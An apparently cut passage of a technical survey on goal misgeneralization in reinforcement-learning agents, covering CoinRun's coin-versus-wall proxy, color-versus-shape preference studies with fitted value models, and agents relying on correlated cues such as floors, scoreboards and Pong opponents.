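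Both helpers earned reward for getting the coin, so the second would have benefited from any available coin signal. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal signals don't represent the coin at all, which is probably too strong. Ledges were a good substitute for the coin in these levels, so the second helper might have learned to use them even if a weak coin signal was present, much as the original agent had learned to move right. But the first helper could also see the ledges and still used the coin, so the coin must at least have been much harder to read from the agent's signals than from the image.

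The second-to-last layer may lack a coin signal that earlier layers have. Hilton's coin feature was in the middle of the network, and later layers can discard information that isn't needed to choose an action or estimate value. A researcher could find where the signal disappears by training a simple classifier on each layer to predict whether a coin is in view. If the signal survives in the middle layers when the coin is moved, the agent detects the coin but makes little use of it.

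### Causal confusion

The agent's mistake can also be called *causal confusion*, in which a model relies on something that merely accompanies the real cause. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses CoinRun as an example in which agents can confuse running to the right with getting the coin. It notes that earlier work treated causal confusion as a reason models fail to learn goal-directed behavior at all, whereas in CoinRun it leads agents to pursue the wrong goal competently.

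In the game, moving right leads to touching the coin, and touching the coin leads to reward. An agent that learned only "moving right leads to reward" would make the same predictions in every training level. This account has one fewer step, so a learner biased towards simplicity would tend to prefer it. That is a better reason to consider moving right the simpler goal than any comparison between detecting a wall and detecting a coin.

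*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) studies systems that have to learn the reward, and so may learn the wrong one. It distinguishes this problem from goal misgeneralization, in which the correct reward is present throughout training. The CoinRun agent's mistake must therefore lie in what it learned about how to get that reward.

The term "causal confusion" fits the actor better than the critic. Moving right causes the agent to get the coin in training, so the actor has learned a cause of the reward but left out the coin, which connects the two. The wall that the critic values marks where the coin will be but doesn't cause the agent to get it. Neither part needs an explicit causal model for this to happen. The term also doesn't explain why the actor and the critic were confused by different things.

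### Tests that could still separate the goals

As far as the published experiments show, nobody has yet explained in detail how the signals in a CoinRun network produce this behavior. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in reverse-engineering neural networks, cites *Understanding RL Vision* as a motivating paper. A copy of the list, *rl interpretability 15*, includes the problem of using Hilton's work to predict the CoinRun agent's misgeneralization from its network. Looking only at attributions to the critic in ordinary levels would probably have led to a wrong prediction, because the coin received positive attribution there. Attributions to the probability of moving right would be more relevant, since they concern the actor.

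Hilton's team also developed a way to edit a network's weights so that later layers no longer receive a chosen feature. When they removed the buzzsaw feature, the share of levels that the agent failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, with no measurable effect on its other abilities. They also removed the feature for enemies moving left, but not the features for coins or walls. Removing the coin feature could test the coin's influence on the actor. If the agent then missed moved coins as often as it misses invisible ones, the feature would account for whatever attraction the coin has.

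A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the network could have other ways of detecting coins. When the team made the buzzsaws invisible instead, the original agent failed 32.20 percent of levels because of them, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

Testing whether the actor pursues the coin and wall as a combined object requires changing the levels. The experimenter could start the agent in the middle and place the coin, the wall or both to its left, within view, so that moving toward them couldn't be mistaken for a habit of moving right. If the agent ran right every time, the experimenter would still have to check that it could move left at all. A few additional training levels with an unrelated reward on the left would be enough, as long as they contained no coin or wall.

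## Color and shape: whether agents value features separately or in combination

Color and shape are easier to study as parts of one goal than a coin and a wall. Moving a coin or a wall changes the layout of the level, but an experimenter can recolor an object without changing the rest of the maze. The agent's goal is ambiguous in the same way as with the coin and wall, since an agent trained to reach a yellow line might pursue yellow things, lines, both, valued separately, or only yellow lines.

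### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent values color and shape separately or in combination. They trained it in Maze II, a version of Procgen's Maze in which the agent is rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line. The line appears at a random spot, so the agent can't use location as a proxy. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. The agent went to the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to get there.

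The agent seems to have generalized by color, but often the line or the gem was missing from the picture it received. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) point out in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* that the game shrinks each picture from 512 to 64 pixels a side before the agent sees it. In the largest mazes, an object then covers between one and four pixels. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared completely in about half and the gem in about a fifth.

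They therefore built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares, which had no dead ends and used pure colors and shapes that the agent could see. This cut the time to train one agent from about 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes, and they trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes. The first agent they trained on a yellow line still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so the disappearing line was not the whole explanation.

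The researchers then repeated the training 100 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the training levels. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20 percent of the time, so the researchers treated a score of 80 percent as a full preference.

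Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem to the red line, and several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. An agent that simply valued yellow more than lines should have chosen the gem both times.

### Detecting the goal through one color channel

The agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so a yellow line on a black background appears in both the red and the green grids, and the agent can learn to find it in either. Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that each agent comes to rely on one of these grids more or less arbitrarily. The table shows what this implies on a black background.

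| Choice in the test | Agent that uses the red channel | Agent that uses the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or green line | Detects only the red line | Detects only the green line |
| Red line or yellow gem | Detects both, and the red line looks just like the training goal | Detects only the gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | Detects only the gem | Detects both, and the green line looks just like the training goal |

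To check this, the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. When these agents chose between a red and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, as if they used both channels. Agents that preferred the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as expected from the table. The first preference explained 56 percent of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), so the channel is an important part of the explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

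The agents that chose the green line over the yellow gem must have responded to shape as well as color. Both objects are bright in the green channel, so an agent that responded only to brightness there would have no reason to prefer the line.

These choices don't show whether the agents added the values of two features or detected a line in one channel as a single feature. Suppose an agent gives separate values to red, green and being a line, so that a yellow gem is worth red plus green. If green is worth the most and red the least, the agent will choose the green line over the gem and the gem over the red line, the same order the table gives for an agent that uses the green channel. One unusual agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it had learned about shape and also liked green, though less than it liked lines. Separate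 values also fit this agent if being a line is worth the most and red the least. Distinguishing the two explanations requires measuring how strong the preferences are, as well as their order.

Langosco and colleagues found the same behavior with several random seeds, which suggests that the learner's biases determine the goal. The study of 100 agents weakens this argument, because agents that agree in one separation test may still have learned different goals. With textured backgrounds, the agents looked fairly consistent when tested with a red line, but a green line revealed differences between them. The background textures are not evenly spread over the three color channels, which probably biased most agents towards the green one. With black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines looked much more alike.

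Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three color channels. Only one agent was both highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A study with five or ten seeds would almost certainly miss such a rare exception.

In another experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel contains the line. A yellow line looks identical in that channel, so these agents were expected to prefer it to a red gem, but they split about evenly between the two, which is still unexplained. When the same agents had to choose between a red and a green line, they picked the red one more than 80 percent of the time, as if they were avoiding the green one, perhaps because they took it for a wall. The green in the yellow line may have led them to avoid it in the same way.

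### Twelve goals and 276 pairs of objects

Brown and Young systematically varied the goal's color (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring), which gave 12 possible goal objects. Their agents moved through mazes of 8 by 8 squares, in which each square had a 20 percent chance of being a wall. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal, which ended the episode, and lost 0.1 points for every other step.

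The researchers trained 12 agents on one goal each for 3 million steps. They then copied each agent eight times and trained every copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black goal. They left out blue in the second stage because it should behave like red, as each occupies one channel. The first analysis covered these 12 one-stage and 96 two-stage agents. The second added 190 agents whose training mazes could also contain a distractor, an object that gave no reward, for a total of 298.

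Each test maze contained two objects. The tests added green as a color and the filled circle and hollow diamond as shapes, which made 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

The agents mostly made consistent choices between objects they had never seen together, although nothing in training required this. Brown and Young used the Elo system from chess to give each object a single score for each agent. The difference between two objects' scores determines the predicted probability that the agent chooses one over the other. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict choices in the rest. In 89.73 percent of those remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the agent more often chose the object with the higher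 score.

This result means that one value per object can summarize an agent's preferences, but that value need not be the sum of a color value and a shape value. An agent that gave a red cross a high score and every other object the same low score would also be perfectly consistent.

The one-stage agents, however, tended to pursue objects that shared one feature with their training goal. This does not fit a strictly combined goal, because an agent that valued only red crosses would treat a blue cross or a red ring like any other object. Shape usually attracted the agents more than color did. The cross had the strongest effect and black the weakest. One exception was the agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

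The two-stage agents kept some of their old preferences. One agent, trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage.

When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more, and the new feature gained less value. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross did. Blocking predicts this, because an agent that has learned to pursue red is already attracted to a red cross. Some agents didn't lose reward when their goal changed, because they were already pursuing a feature of the new goal. The order of the stages made a clear difference when the goals shared a feature, but not when they had nothing in common.

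### Why color won in one study and shape in the other

Brown and Young attribute the strength of shape to the inductive biases of convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. They cite earlier work on image classifiers. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) reports that this work found trained networks grouped new objects by shape rather than color, but that later research argued such networks rely on local texture. The agents in Maze II were also convolutional networks, so this bias alone can't explain why the two studies disagree.

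Training experience can change whether an agent favors color or shape. Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, trained agents in a simulated room to walk up to whichever of two objects matched a one-word instruction, which named a color or a shape. One additional word, such as "dax", was ambiguous because it always went with a black pencil. In the test, the agent was given "dax" and chose between a pencil of a new color and a new object in black. Agents that had learned eight color words and eight shape words chose by color, while those that had learned 20 shape words and no color words chose by shape.

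Hill and colleagues suggest that color has an advantage when training is balanced because the network receives color directly in the pixels but has to work out shape from many pixels together. Image classifiers give some support to this. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) compared cues that predicted the label equally well and found that networks of quite different designs relied on them in a consistent order. Color was a strong cue in pictures of simple shapes.

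Differences between the images probably explain much of the disagreement. An object of one to four pixels, as in the largest Maze II levels, hardly has a shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, each object was drawn in a 16-by-16-pixel square, so its shape was easy to see. The walls in those mazes were also black, so an agent could not easily find a black goal by its color. Agents trained on black objects generalized by shape, which lowered the average for color.

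The color channels may also have mattered. If the open squares in Brown and Young's mazes were white, red and blue crosses would both be dark in the green channel and look identical. An agent that relied on this channel would pursue crosses of either color and seem to prefer shape. A green cross would be invisible in that channel. The test included green crosses, so one could check whether agents trained on red crosses pursued blue crosses much more than green ones.

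If this is right, the two studies don't contradict each other. In both, the agent would have used whichever channel let it find its goal, and the choice of colors would have determined whether the test objects differed in that channel.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from a description of its training alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them.

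1. **Describe the object.** A list φ has ten entries, one for each of the four colors and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for "red", a 1 for "cross" and a 0 everywhere else.
2. **Calculate its value.** The ten adjustable numbers form a list *w*. A table of numbers *S*, the *saliency matrix*, converts *w* into a value for each feature. The object's value is the sum of the values of its color and its shape:

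   *V* = φ · *Sw*

3. **Turn the value into a choice.** If the maze contains only the goal, the probability that the agent reaches it is *p* = e<sup>*V*</sup> / (1 + e<sup>*V*</sup>). With two objects, each one's probability is its own e<sup>*V*</sup> divided by the sum of both plus 1, where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
4. **Simulate training.** The method changes *w* in small steps that increase *p* + τ*h*(*p*). The function *h*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is one half. It stops the value from growing forever, and τ sets its weight. A second stage of training starts with the *w* that the first stage produced.
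5. **Fit the constants.** *S*, τ and the starting value of *w* are the same for all agents. The researchers adjusted these 57 numbers until the predicted choices matched the observed ones as closely as possible.

The size of each step in the simulation follows from the chain rule. The slope of *p* + τ*h*(*p*) with respect to *p* is 1 + τ log((1 − *p*)/*p*), which equals 1 − τ*V* because (1 − *p*)/*p* is e<sup>−*V*</sup>. The slope of *p* with respect to *V* is *p*(1 − *p*), and the slope of *V* with respect to *w* is *S*<sup>T</sup>φ, where *S*<sup>T</sup> is *S* with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying the three gives the update:

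change in *w* ∝ (1 − τ*V*) *p*(1 − *p*) *S*<sup>T</sup>φ

As in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the values of an object's features are all updated using the same error, which here is the difference between the object's total value and a target of 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the target is 1.43. At that value, the simulated agent reaches a lone goal 81 percent of the time.

Every step changes *w* in the same direction, *S*<sup>T</sup>φ, so the end point is easy to calculate. If training starts from *w*<sub>0</sub> and continues until *V* reaches 1/τ, the result is

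*w* = *w*<sub>0</sub> + [(1/τ − φ · *Sw*<sub>0</sub>) / ‖*S*<sup>T</sup>φ‖²] *S*<sup>T</sup>φ

The bracket is the remaining gap divided by the squared length of *S*<sup>T</sup>φ. The lists *w* that give the goal a value of 1/τ form a flat surface, and training moves *w* to the nearest point on it (a *projection*). Training on a second goal then moves *w* from there to the nearest point on that goal's own surface. Old preferences persist because this second stage makes the smallest change to *w* that gives the new goal its target value.

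### What one feature is worth after training on two

The same formula gives the value of a single feature after the agent has trained on an object with two. Suppose *w* starts at zero and the goal has features *a* and *b*. Let *K* stand for *SS*<sup>T</sup>. Multiplying the formula for *w* by *S* gives the list of feature values:

*Sw* = (1/τ) *K*φ / (φ · *K*φ)

Only *a* and *b* have a 1 in φ, so the entry for *a* in *K*φ is *K*<sub>aa</sub> + *K*<sub>ab</sub>, and φ · *K*φ is *K*<sub>aa</sub> + *K*<sub>bb</sub> + 2*K*<sub>ab</sub>. The value of *a* alone is therefore

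*V*<sub>a</sub> = (1/τ) (*K*<sub>aa</sub> + *K*<sub>ab</sub>) / (*K*<sub>aa</sub> + *K*<sub>bb</sub> + 2*K*<sub>ab</sub>)

*K*<sub>aa</sub> and *K*<sub>bb</sub> are the saliences of the two features. *K*<sub>ab</sub> describes what Brown and Young call *feature confusion*, in which training on one feature raises or lowers the value of the other. Without confusion, the features split the value in proportion to their salience, as under the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

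In the fitted model, red has a salience of 4.516, the cross has a salience of 8.882, and the confusion between them is −0.414. After training on a red cross, red alone is worth 33 percent of the goal's value (4.102/12.570) and the cross alone is worth 67 percent. The diamond has a salience of 3.500 and a confusion with red of 0.352, so after training on a red diamond, red is worth 56 percent and the diamond 44 percent. The red diamond result agrees, at least in direction, with the behavior of the agent that preferred red things to diamonds.

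Applying the formula twice gives the values after two stages. The table lists them as fractions of 1/τ.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.56 | 0.44 | −0.14 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Red cross only | 0.33 | −0.04 | 0.67 |

Three of the effects that Brown and Young observed appear in the second row. The diamond keeps nearly all of its value, red becomes more valuable, and the cross ends at 0.25 instead of 0.67. (In the fitted model, *w* starts slightly below zero, which changes the figures but not this pattern.)

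A distractor adds to the update a second term that lowers the value of the distractor's features. If the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red ring, the two terms partly cancel for red. Ignoring confusion, red gains value only in proportion to how often the agent reaches neither object, while the cross shape gains value whenever the agent fails to reach the goal.

### Comparing the sum with the combination

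The model assumes that an object's value is the sum of its feature values, so its accuracy tests that assumption. Brown and Young measured its error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies exactly. They compared the model with a *diagonal* version, which has saliences but no confusion between features, and a *pairwise* version, which gives each pair of features, such as "red and cross", its own value. They also calculated the lowest error possible when fitting values directly to each agent's choices instead of predicting them from its training.

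| Model | Fitted numbers | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0 | 0.3679 |
| Diagonal (sum, no confusion) | 12 | 0.1765 |
| Pairwise (sum plus pairs, no confusion) | 67 | 0.1605 |
| Linear (sum, with confusion) | 57 | 0.1513 |
| Best value for each feature, agent by agent | 2,980 | 0.1247 |
| Best value for each object, agent by agent | 7,152 | 0.0921 |

The proper test of whether agents value features in combination compares the pairwise model with the diagonal model, because neither includes confusion between features. Adding pairs to the diagonal model reduces the error by 9 percent. The pairwise model also had a lower error on agents left out of the fitting (0.1637 against 0.1786), so the extra parameters were not just fitting noise. The linear model predicts the agents' choices better than the pairwise model, but it also includes confusion between features,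 so its better predictions do not show that value is additive.

This is only weak evidence that the agents valued combinations, because the pairwise model doesn't include confusion between red and crosses, and a value for "red and cross" can partly make up for that. The pairwise model's advantage is also doubtful when episodes in which the agent reached neither object are excluded. The diagonal model then has the lower error (0.0823 against 0.0856), although the pairwise model more often identifies the preferred object (77.3 percent against 75.3). The pairs may mostly help predict whether the agent will reach either object. The obvious next step is a model with both pairs and confusion.

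The last two rows of the table avoid this problem because they don't depend on any theory of how training works. Giving each object its own value for each agent reduces the error from 0.3679 to 0.0921. Giving each feature a value and adding those values achieves 88 percent of that reduction. An object's value is therefore mostly, but not entirely, the sum of separate values for its color and shape. Chance can explain very little of the remaining gap of 0.0326, because each agent's values are estimated from 27,600 episodes.

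The gap could instead arise because some combinations are harder to see, such as a black object whose shape looks like part of a wall at low resolution. A fairer test would apply the four-scene comparison to each agent's own training goal. For an agent trained on a red cross, the test would add the scores of the red cross and the blue ring, then subtract those of the red ring and the blue cross. If the values of color and shape just add, the result is zero. If the result is positive for the trained combination and close to zero for others, the agent has learned to value the combination itself. Brown and Young have published their data, so this test needs no new training.

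The one-stage agents alone can't rule out Pearce's theory either, in which a new object gets its value from a familiar one it resembles. Brown and Young interpret *SS*<sup>T</sup> as a measure of similarity between objects, and after a single stage their model gives each new object a value proportional to its similarity to the goal. The two-stage agents are more informative because they have learned about two objects, and the theories differ on how what they learned about each combines.

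Agents that follow instructions also provide evidence that a network can separate color from shape. In *Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement*, Lin, Azaman and colleagues (2023) trained three agents to go to the object named by a color and a shape, such as "red sphere". The agents trained on 20 combinations and also learned to find five they had never trained on. They needed about 67,000 episodes to master the training combinations and 95,000 to master the new ones.

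The delay suggests that the agents at first relied partly on the particular combinations. Their average rewards also fell to between 0 and 3 points when the instruction named only a color or only a shape, from at least 9 on the original task. Incomplete instructions were new to them, so this doesn't prove that they had failed to separate the features. Their training favored separation much more than Brown and Young's did, because each color appeared with four different shapes. A one-stage agent, like a CoinRun agent, sees only one combination.

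### From one object to a coin and a wall

Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show how much the seed can affect this kind of preference. Averages over many agents are more reliable than any single case, but the 96 two-stage agents in the first analysis are not fully independent. They began as copies of the same 12 networks, so if one network had an unusual preference for red, its eight copies would have started with that preference too.

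Generalizing from color and shape to a coin and a wall is a bigger problem, because color and shape belong to one object and occupy the same pixels. A single filter in the network's first layer can detect part of that combination by responding to a stroke of a particular color. To detect a coin beside a wall, the network has to combine signals from different places, probably in a later layer. If anything, this should make agents less likely to learn a combined goal for the coin and the wall than for a red cross, and they seem to value even the red cross mostly for its separate features.

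An agent can't approach a red cross's color without approaching its shape, whereas it can go to a wall and leave the coin behind. Brown and Young's distractors were separate objects, but the agents earned nothing for reaching them, and no other object was always next to a training goal. Their model therefore hasn't been tested on a case like CoinRun, where approaching either object leads to the reward.

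*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes an experiment in which an image classifier was given pictures that each contained a circle and a square at random positions. The color of each shape predicted the label equally well, but the network relied more on whichever shape was larger. When one shape was four times as available to the network as the other, by a measure based on its size in the image, the network favored it even if it was the less reliable predictor. A CoinRun wall covers far more of the picture than a coin does. If the result carries over to agents, the wall should be more salient and the agent should assign it most of the value, even where the coin predicts the reward slightly better.

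## Whether agents rely on boxes, floors and backgrounds near the target

A red cross has its color and shape in the same place, but many other features that predict reward only accompany the target, such as the floor of a maze, the clouds behind a game character or an opponent who follows the ball. An agent that does worse when such a feature changes may have been seeking the feature itself, or using it only as a sign of where the target was. It may also just perform badly in scenes that look unfamiliar.

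These explanations predict different mistakes. If an experimenter moves the feature away from the target, an agent that seeks the feature goes to it. An agent that uses the feature as a sign goes to where the target would normally have been, which may be somewhere else. An agent that is merely disrupted by the change makes mistakes in no consistent direction. All three can lower the score, so a record of where the agent went helps distinguish them.

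### A floor that shows which way to turn

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, tested two reinforcement-learning agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm. Agent A had trained only on mazes where the type of floor, grass or sand, always indicated which side the pill was on. Agent B had trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position. In mazes like those agent A had trained on, both agents reached the pill at least 98.7 percent of the time, so they could not be told apart by watching them there.

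The experimenters then varied the pill's position and the floor independently. One can calculate from their results how many percentage points each change added to the probability that the agent went left.

| Change | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pill moved from the right arm to the left | 0.9 | 99.2 |
| Floor changed from the kind paired with "right" to the kind paired with "left" | 98.3 | 1.2 |

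Agent A followed the floor and agent B followed the pill. (The text of the study pairs sand with the left arm, while its table of results implies grass. This must be a labeling slip, since agent A nearly always found the pill in ordinary mazes.)

Both changes were necessary. When the pill's position no longer depended on the floor, agent A reached the pill in about half of the mazes, and so would an agent that turned at random. Déletang and colleagues calculate this kind of result with the *adjustment formula*:

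P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ<sub>*f*</sub> P(left | floor *f*, pill left) × P(floor *f*)

Here "do" marks a variable that the experimenter sets rather than observes. In agent A's training mazes, a pill on the left always comes with the same kind of floor. The formula instead weights each floor by how often it occurs overall, about half the time. An agent that always follows the floor goes left with probability 1 on one floor and 0 on the other, which averages to one half. A random agent also averages one half, but it wouldn't react to a change of floor, whereas agent A reacted almost every time.

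Agent A therefore used the floor as a sign. The floor covers the whole maze, so the agent can't have been going to it. It is less clear whether the floor was a sign of the pill or only a cue to turn left. Reaching either end of the maze ended the episode, so an agent that arrived at the empty end couldn't go back. If the episode continued, an agent seeking the pill should go back for it, while one that had only learned which way to turn might stay where it was.

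The pill may also have had some influence that this test could not detect. Déletang and colleagues describe the floor as the more salient feature, and an agent will follow a much stronger cue whenever it conflicts with a weaker one. An experimenter could test this by putting agent A in a maze with a third, unfamiliar kind of floor and checking whether it went to the pill.

A second experiment by the same team shows an agent using a wall as a sign of where the reward was. A tile at the start of a wide corridor showed which end of the maze held the reward, and the agents could see only one tile around them. Two agents, one with an internal memory and one without, each reached the reward in at least 97.7 percent of runs. The experimenters then pushed each agent to the opposite wall partway along the corridor. The agent with a memory still reached the reward in 99.6 percent of runs, but the agent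 without one did so in only 10.7 percent after one cue and 0.4 percent after the other.

The agent without a memory had been walking along the wall on the reward's side, so its position recorded what the tile had shown. Once it was next to the other wall, it went to the other end. Someone who saw only that it stayed near a wall might have concluded that it was seeking walls.

### Scoreboards and clouds

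Agents can also rely on parts of the picture far from anything they need to reach. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a game in which a character runs through a scrolling landscape. The agent was rewarded for moving right, so its intended goal was the same as the CoinRun agent's proxy goal.

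The researchers made *saliency maps*, which mark the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top left corner, as well as clouds and background textures, all of which change as the character advances. The game always responds the same way to the same button presses, so the timer indicates how far a practiced agent should have got. The background slides backward as the character moves forward.

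When the researchers showed an agent only the scoreboard, it still learned to earn a reward of 5,000, the level at which they had stopped training the first agent. This shows that the scoreboard contains enough information to play that well, but an agent that sees the whole picture might not rely on it. Similarly, a CoinRun agent that can see need not play like the blind policy that reached the coin in half of the levels. Freezing the timer for an agent trained on the whole picture would be a better test.

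The clouds are harder to interpret because an agent can't reach them but can make them scroll, which in this game is the same as moving right. An agent that seeks scrolling clouds would behave just like one that seeks progress until an experimenter kept the background still while the character moved. The saliency maps cannot show which of these goals an agent has.

Saliency maps are also easy to misread. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) examined maps of an agent playing Amidar, an Atari game in which enemies pursue the player. From the maps, the researchers got the impression that enemies close to the player had higher saliency. But when they measured the distances, and then moved the enemies, they found that distance had at most a very weak effect on saliency.

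The maps are more trustworthy when the researcher already knows what to look for. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) added "hint pixels" to the top of each Atari frame to indicate the action that an expert agent was most likely to choose. Networks trained with these hints could ignore the game and copy the answer, while control networks had random values in the same pixels and needed to use the game itself. The saliency maps clearly distinguished the two groups in all three games tested. Both groups were trained to predict the expert's actions, which is imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning. The hints were useful only as a sign of the correct action.

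A network learning to predict reward could use an on-screen score as a shortcut. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) used supervised learning, with no agent involved, to train networks to predict the reward in Atari games, where scoring a point gives a reward of 1. In Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball, the network was most sensitive to the ball's position, even though the score was on the screen. The paper still recommends removing the score display when testing reward-learning methods. It also found that saliency predicted how sensitive a learned reward was to changes in the game, but not whether an agent that maximized this reward would still play well after the change.

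### An opponent that follows the ball

In the Atari game Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent keeps its paddle level with the ball, so the two heights are almost perfectly correlated. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents learn to use the opponent's height to estimate where the ball is. One agent trained with PPO reached the maximum score in the ordinary game. When the researchers hid the opponent, the agent moved down in one situation and missed the ball as a result. A map of what influenced the agent in the ordinary game would have led an observer to think it understood how to return the ball behind its opponent.

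The original evidence comes from *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), which built agents whose decisions can be read as a decision tree based on object positions. In Pong, the tree used the height of the opponent's paddle. When the opponent became invisible but kept playing, both these agents and ordinary deep networks suffered "catastrophic performance drops".

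They suggest that the agents relied on the paddle because the ball flickers on the screen. If so, the paddle was a steadier indicator of the ball's height than the ball itself, and nothing in training penalized the agents for relying on it. The floor in the T-maze had no such advantage over a pill that the agent could see.

The loss of performance would be weak evidence by itself, because agents often fail when something familiar disappears. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) compares how agents perform on Atari games and on simplified versions of them. Performance dropped sharply on the simplified versions across several algorithms and network designs, although the changes did not make the games harder for people. An agent might play worse without a visible opponent because it had never seen that side of the screen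 empty.

A different change to Pong makes this less likely. Dillies and colleagues report that agents also do worse if the opponent stays visible but stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent. Every object is still on the screen, but the opponent's height no longer matches the ball's. Together with the decision tree, this is good evidence that the agents used the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

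The agents can't have been trying to reach the opponent's paddle, because it is on the other side of the screen. But they may have learned to match its height without treating that height as evidence about anything. An experimenter could check this by holding the opponent's paddle at one height, sending the ball to another, and recording which one the agent's paddle follows. An agent that combines information from both should end up somewhere in between, or switch to the ball as it comes closer.

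Dillies and colleagues' analysis tool made a similar mistake. It searches for equations that describe how the values in the game's memory change, favouring simple ones. For the opponent's movement, it selected an equation that sets the paddle's vertical speed equal to the ball's. This equation is correct most of the time, but the paddle actually moves towards the ball, which takes a more complicated equation to describe.

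### Irrelevant and relevant companions

The floor in the T-maze has no bearing on how to get the pill, but the opponent's paddle in Pong matters because a player has to hit the ball past it to score. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between these situations. A *distraction correlation* is between something relevant to the task and something irrelevant, while a *composition correlation* is between two relevant things.

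The researchers built four tasks of each kind, in simulators of a robot arm and a car. The agents learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), another reinforcement learning method that trains an actor and a critic. They received a list of numbers, such as positions and colors, instead of a picture. In the test, the researchers broke or reversed the correlation. The table gives the average test reward as a fraction of what the same method earned under training conditions.

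| Task | What went together in training | Kind | Reward in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | A cube's color and its side of the table | Distraction | 0.58 |
| Wipe | The shape of a dirty patch and a cube's position | Distraction | 0.16 |
| Brightness | Daylight and heavy traffic | Distraction | 0.56 |
| CarType | A vehicle's type and its speed | Distraction | 0.63 |
| Stack | A cube's side of the table and a plate's side | Composition | 0.26 |
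| Door | A door's distance and its handle's height | Composition | 0.08 |
| Behavior | Another car's presence and its aggressive driving | Composition | 0.13 |
| Crossing | A green light and pedestrians crossing | Composition | 0.81 |

In Lift, the cube was green on the left side of the table and red on the right, and the test swapped the colors. In Stack, the cube and the plate were always on the same side, and the test put them on opposite sides. Agents lost more reward on average in the composition tasks (0.32 remained, against 0.48), but the results within each kind vary too much to establish a general difference from eight tasks.

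A better reason for the distinction is that a remedy can work for one kind of correlation and not the other. Ding and colleagues added a penalty on the weights in the first layer of the actor and the critic, which encourages the network to ignore inputs it doesn't need. This made the agents more robust to distraction correlations but did not help with composition correlations. A robot can lift a cube without using its color, but to stack the cube on a plate it needs the positions of both, so it has to learn that the two positions may vary independently.

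The wall in CoinRun fits neither category neatly. It has no effect on the reward, so it is a distraction from the coin, but the agent still has to detect walls because they block its path. The penalty would also be hard to apply to a picture because the same pixel may show a wall in one frame and a coin in the next, whereas a feature in Ding and colleagues' lists can have its own entries.

### How a robot arm fails when the colors are swapped

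The Lift scores do not show where the arm went. An agent that used color as a sign of position should have reached left for a green cube that was now on the right, while one that was merely confused by the unfamiliar combination should have missed in various ways.

Ding and colleagues also tested this agent with the usual colors but with random noise added to its inputs. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowered its reward to 0.77, and noise of 0.1 lowered it to 0.46, which is lower than its reward with the colors swapped. Almost any change to its inputs might therefore have hurt it.

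The results for the researchers' own training method, RSC-SAC, make this less likely. It creates additional training data in which the correlations no longer hold, as follows:

1. It selects one number in a recorded state, such as one that describes the cube's color.
2. It looks for another recorded state where this number is very different but the others are similar, and copies the number over.
3. A second network, trained to predict what each action leads to, estimates the next state and the reward for the altered state.
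4. The agent trains on a mixture of real and altered data.

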